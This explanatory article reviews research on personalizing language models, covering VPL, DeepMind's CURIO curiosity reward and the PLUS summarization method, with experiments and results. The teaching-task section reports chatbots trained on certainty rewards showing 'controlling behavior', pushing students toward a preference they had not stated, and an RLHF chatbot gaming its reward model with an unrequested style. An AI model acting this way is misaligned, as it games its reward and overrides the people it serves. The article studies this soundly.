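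VPL has performed well in some tests by other researchers. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), it was the strongest of the existing methods that describe each user by a few learned numbers. Each method picked the best of 64 candidate texts for users of Amazon, Yelp and Google, judged by overlap with a reference text, and the paper's new method only matched VPL. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) also reports strong results on personal questions, using a version of VPL that its researchers rebuilt from its published description. They suggest VPL may have done well because it could draw on 16 choices from each user, while the other methods had two or four.

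## How did his later work learn about users from conversations and written summaries?

VPL can adapt to a new user only after they have compared some pairs of outputs, and many other methods need a long record of past activity. Wan's project at Google DeepMind, CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective), needs no data gathered in advance. It trains a chatbot to learn about people while talking to them. A chatbot that gives fitness advice might learn to ask about injuries and daily routine before it recommends a sport.

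Wan and Wu wrote the paper with Abdulhai, Jaques and Lior Shani, a Google researcher who had led work on reinforcement learning over whole conversations. They released it in April 2025 and revised it in July, before NeurIPS published it. The CURIO figures below come from the July revision.

### A reward for getting to know someone

When researchers apply RLHF to whole conversations, the reward model usually gives one score at the end. Wan and colleagues see two problems with this. First, a good question in the first turn may help only much later, and a single final score doesn't show which turn helped. Second, if most users in training are similar, a chatbot can score fairly well by serving them and never learn to ask questions.

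CURIO assumes that each user has a type, which stays the same throughout the conversation and which the chatbot can't see. The type affects both how the user replies and what the user likes. Four language models take part in training:

1. The chatbot being trained writes a message.
2. A simulated user of a particular type replies.
3. A user model reads the conversation so far and gives a probability for each possible type. These probabilities are its belief, and they determine an extra reward for that turn.
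4. When the conversation ends, a reward model scores all of it, as in ordinary RLHF.

Suppose each student learns best either from stories or from hands-on activities, and one student learns best from stories. The user model starts with a belief of 0.5 in the right style. That belief rises to 0.8 after the first exchange with the teacher and 0.9 after the second, then stays at 0.9 after the third. If the extra reward is the gain in belief, the rewards for the three turns are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

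Another option is to reward each turn by how far the belief exceeds chance, which is 0.5 here. The same turns then earn 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The last turn reveals nothing new about the student but earns as much as the one before, so a chatbot could collect more reward by talking for longer.

Rewarding the gain also has a mathematical justification, called potential-based reward shaping. The extra reward for turn $t$ must have the form

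$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(b_{t+1}) - \Phi(b_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the belief before the turn and $b_{t+1}$ the belief after it. The potential $\Phi$ turns a belief into a number, in this case the probability of the student's true type. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that adding a reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best. The reward for accuracy above chance doesn't have this form, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

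The proof adds up the rewards over a conversation of $T$ turns. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(b_T) - \Phi(b_0)$$

The starting belief is the same whatever the chatbot does. In an endless conversation, the discount shrinks the final term to zero. In a conversation that ends, the guarantee strictly requires the potential to return to a fixed value, such as zero, at the end. If the chatbot keeps the 0.4 it earned in the example, it has some incentive to learn about the student even when that doesn't help with the lesson.

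Wan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, which changes the three rewards in the example to 0.26, 0.055 and −0.045. The chatbot therefore receives a small penalty for a turn that reveals nothing. The theorem applies only to the best possible policy, which training may never find. The researchers hope that frequent small rewards make a good policy easier to learn.

### Recommending exercise

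In the first experiment, the chatbot acted as a health adviser that had to question a simulated user over several turns and then recommend one exercise strategy. Each user's profile, written in advance, determined the correct strategy, and the chatbot earned the final reward only if it recommended that one.

A chatbot trained only on example conversations succeeded 54% of the time. Ordinary RLHF over whole conversations raised this to 68.5%, and the best version of CURIO reached 87.5%.

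The ordinary method did noticeably worse on users who were not in its training data. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorised links between superficial details and particular strategies, while CURIO had learned which questions distinguish different kinds of users. The task suits CURIO especially well because the right facts about the user determine the answer, whereas most conversations require more than understanding the person.

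### Teaching and "controlling behavior"

The second experiment was closer to that situation. It used a simulated teaching task from Shani's earlier work, in which one language model teaches a topic to another. Each student preferred either stories or hands-on activities. Google's Gemini then compared pairs of conversations, judging separately which one suited the student better and which one was better overall.

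Wan and colleagues tried three rewards based on the student's true type: accuracy above chance, the gain in accuracy, and the gain in the logarithm of accuracy. Chatbots trained with these rewards won 63% to 75% of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF chatbot on personalization. Only the chatbot trained with the logarithmic reward also won most comparisons on overall quality (57.5%).

The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Ignoring the discount, raising the correct belief from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 0.6 to the reward, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 subtracts about 1.6. With the plain gain, the same changes add and subtract 0.4. The quality result is a little surprising, because the ordinary chatbot had trained on the same prompt that Gemini later used to judge quality. One possible explanation is that lessons are better when they match the student's preferred style.

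Wan announced the results in a Bluesky thread on 8 July 2025, writing that CURIO could personalize without harming coherence or quality "with a proper reward choice". The qualification matters because two of the three accuracy-based rewards did not win on quality.

Other versions of CURIO rewarded the chatbot when the user model became more certain, whether or not it was right. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all types seem equally likely. Suppose the user model's belief that our student prefers stories falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The model is now fairly sure that the student prefers hands-on activities, and the chatbot gets the same reward as if the belief had risen to 0.9. A reward based on the true type would instead subtract 0.4, because the student does prefer stories.

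In the teaching task, chatbots trained this way did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. When a student expressed a preference for stories, the chatbot would still insist on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". Similarly, the ordinary RLHF chatbot settled on a "role-playing video" style that neither type of student had asked for, because its reward model gave that style a high score regardless of the student.

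The researchers describe controlling behaviour in two ways. On Bluesky, Wan said that the chatbot convinces the user to adopt a preference that is easier to cater to. The project page also says that it convinces the user model that the person belongs to a certain type. The difference matters for real people because the first changes what somebody wants, while the second only makes the system's estimate of that person wrong. The example of the insistent teacher fits the second description at least as well, since the student had already stated a different preference.

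Rewards tied to the true type reduce the problem because the chatbot gains nothing from a confident wrong guess. But they require a correct label for every user in training, which a simulator can supply because somebody wrote the user's profile beforehand. Real people have no such label, and their preferences can change during a conversation, sometimes for good reasons.

Labels may matter less in some tasks. According to the blog post *deepmind curio*, a reward for certainty alone reached about 84% in the exercise task but did much worse in the teaching task. This is likely because the final exercise reward still depended on the correct strategy, so the chatbot couldn't succeed by being sure of the wrong one, while the teaching task had no such check.

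In autumn 2025, CURIO won the Madrona Prize, which the Seattle venture capital firm Madrona awards at the Allen School's research showcase for both research and commercial potential. CURIO would appeal to companies because a chatbot that gets to know new customers by itself doesn't need their history. But the evidence came entirely from simulated users, and the judge of the teaching conversations was a language model too.

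### Describing users in words

*Preference Learning Using Summarization*, or PLUS, again uses information from the past. It writes a short description in ordinary English, such as a note that the user wants to hear about cats, and gives it to the reward model. VPL used a list of numbers instead, which nobody can read. HyunJi Nam of Stanford University led the work, with co-authors Wan, Liu, Jaques, Peter Ahnn of DoorDash and Jianxun Lian of Microsoft Research Asia.

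An ordinary language model can summarize a conversation, but it may pick out the wrong details. In one test, the only relevant detail was whether a user preferred cats or dogs. An untrained summarizer wrote in one attempt that a user liked affectionate and playful pets, and in another that the same user wanted short, factual answers. Neither summary would help a reward model predict the user's next choice.

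Nam and colleagues therefore judge a summary by how well it helps the reward model. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The summarizer reads a user's past conversations or choices and writes a summary $z$.
2. The reward model uses the summary to score two new answers, A and B, of which the user preferred A.
3. The summarizer receives the reward $\log P(A \succ B \mid z)$, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability. Reinforcement learning makes summaries that earn high rewards more likely.
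4. The reward model then learns from the same summaries and choices to make better predictions.

If a summary leads the reward model to give the user's actual choice a probability of 80%, the summarizer receives a reward of −0.22. A useless summary that leaves the probability at 50% receives −0.69. Wu's earlier RLPF also rewarded useful summaries, but it relied on a fixed model for predictions. In PLUS, the summarizer and the reward model adapt to each other. This makes training less stable, because the reward for the same summary changes as the reward model learns. Nam and colleagues warn that results may be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

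### How PLUS compares with VPL

The researchers reused the pets and UltraFeedback tests from the VPL paper, with some changes. They added a harder version of the pets test, in which the models trained on users who preferred cats or dogs and then had to predict the choices of users who preferred birds or rabbits. The table gives the percentage of choices that a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters predicted correctly, averaged over three training runs.

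| Method | Pets | Pets, new animals | UltraFeedback, two types | UltraFeedback, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 44.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.5 |
| VPL | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| User's full history, no summary | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Untrained summarizer | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| PLUS | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| Model told the user's true preference | 100 | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

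With two types of user, PLUS did as well as a model that had been told each user's preference. With four types, it closed about half the gap between the standard model and the model told the preferences. VPL hardly improved on the standard model in either case. VPL's score with two types is far below the 75% it achieved in the original paper, but the tests differ. In the new test, the conversations that described a user varied between training and testing, so a method could not succeed by memorising the answers to a fixed survey.

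This comparison supports the disappointing results other teams got with VPL. Nam and colleagues were also presenting a competing method, but they ran the original VPL code, and Wan and Jaques had helped create VPL.

VPL failed with new animals because it had learned codes for people who like cats and people who like dogs, and neither code applies to someone choosing between a bird and a rabbit. A sentence saying that the user likes birds is useful even to a reward model that was never trained on such a user. Much of the advantage seems to come from using words, since the untrained summarizer already reached 85.8%. The 95% confidence intervals for the untrained summarizer and PLUS overlap, so the extra benefit of training is uncertain on this test.

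Training the summarizer made a clearer difference on UltraFeedback with two types of users. When GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote the summaries for a reward model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 59.3%. PLUS reached 69.4% with a 3-billion-parameter summarizer and the smaller reward model. But with four types, PLUS beat GPT-4o's summaries by only about one point. Both parts of PLUS also needed training. When the researchers trained the summarizer but not the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance or fell below it.

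Unlike VPL, PLUS can also work from ordinary conversations, in which people rarely compare two answers. Without any record of past choices, it predicted 68.3% of new choices with two types of user and 62.5% with four, almost the same as before. A designer can add a hint about which qualities users tend to care about, without knowing which ones matter to a particular person.

### Real users and readable summaries

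Nam and colleagues also tested PLUS on PRISM, the collection of real people's conversations that the LoRe team had used. They trained the reward model on data from 1,000 users and tested how well it predicted each person's choices in a new conversation. PLUS was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 60.4% for VPL and 59.8% for the standard model. All the personalized reward models performed poorly for people who were not in the training data. People discussed whatever they liked in PRISM, and a few conversations may reveal little about what someone will prefer on another topic.

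The summaries were more successful when the researchers gave them to another chatbot. For each of 308 PRISM participants who were not in PLUS's training data, they had GPT-4o answer two new prompts, with and without the person's summary. The answers written with the summary won 72% of the comparisons. With GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, they won 69%. Neither model needed further training, which is useful because outside developers usually can't retrain a company's best model however they like.

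Another reward model, not the participants, judged these answers. The researchers had trained it to take account of what people said in a survey about the qualities they wanted from a chatbot. Stated preferences are a reasonable guide, but people don't always choose what they say they want. The answers were also compared with those from GPT-4o with no information about the user, so the result doesn't separate the effect of PLUS's training from the effect of having any summary.

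Reading the summary also helped GPT-4o predict which of two answers a PRISM user had chosen. Its accuracy rose by 19.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose by only 2.9%.

A written summary lets users see what a system has inferred about them. If a chatbot wrongly infers from one hurried conversation that somebody dislikes detail, that person could spot the error. Nam and colleagues suggest letting people edit summaries or remove information from them, but did not test this. They also recommend removing sensitive information before training, since a summary of private conversations can itself be private.

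A readable summary may not describe the user fairly. The training rewards the summarizer for helping another model predict choices, but doesn't directly reward truth or clarity. One trained summary correctly identified a cat lover but added that the user wanted to exclude "topics related to dogs or human effects". The phrase "human effects" may have helped the reward model, but the user probably wouldn't understand it.
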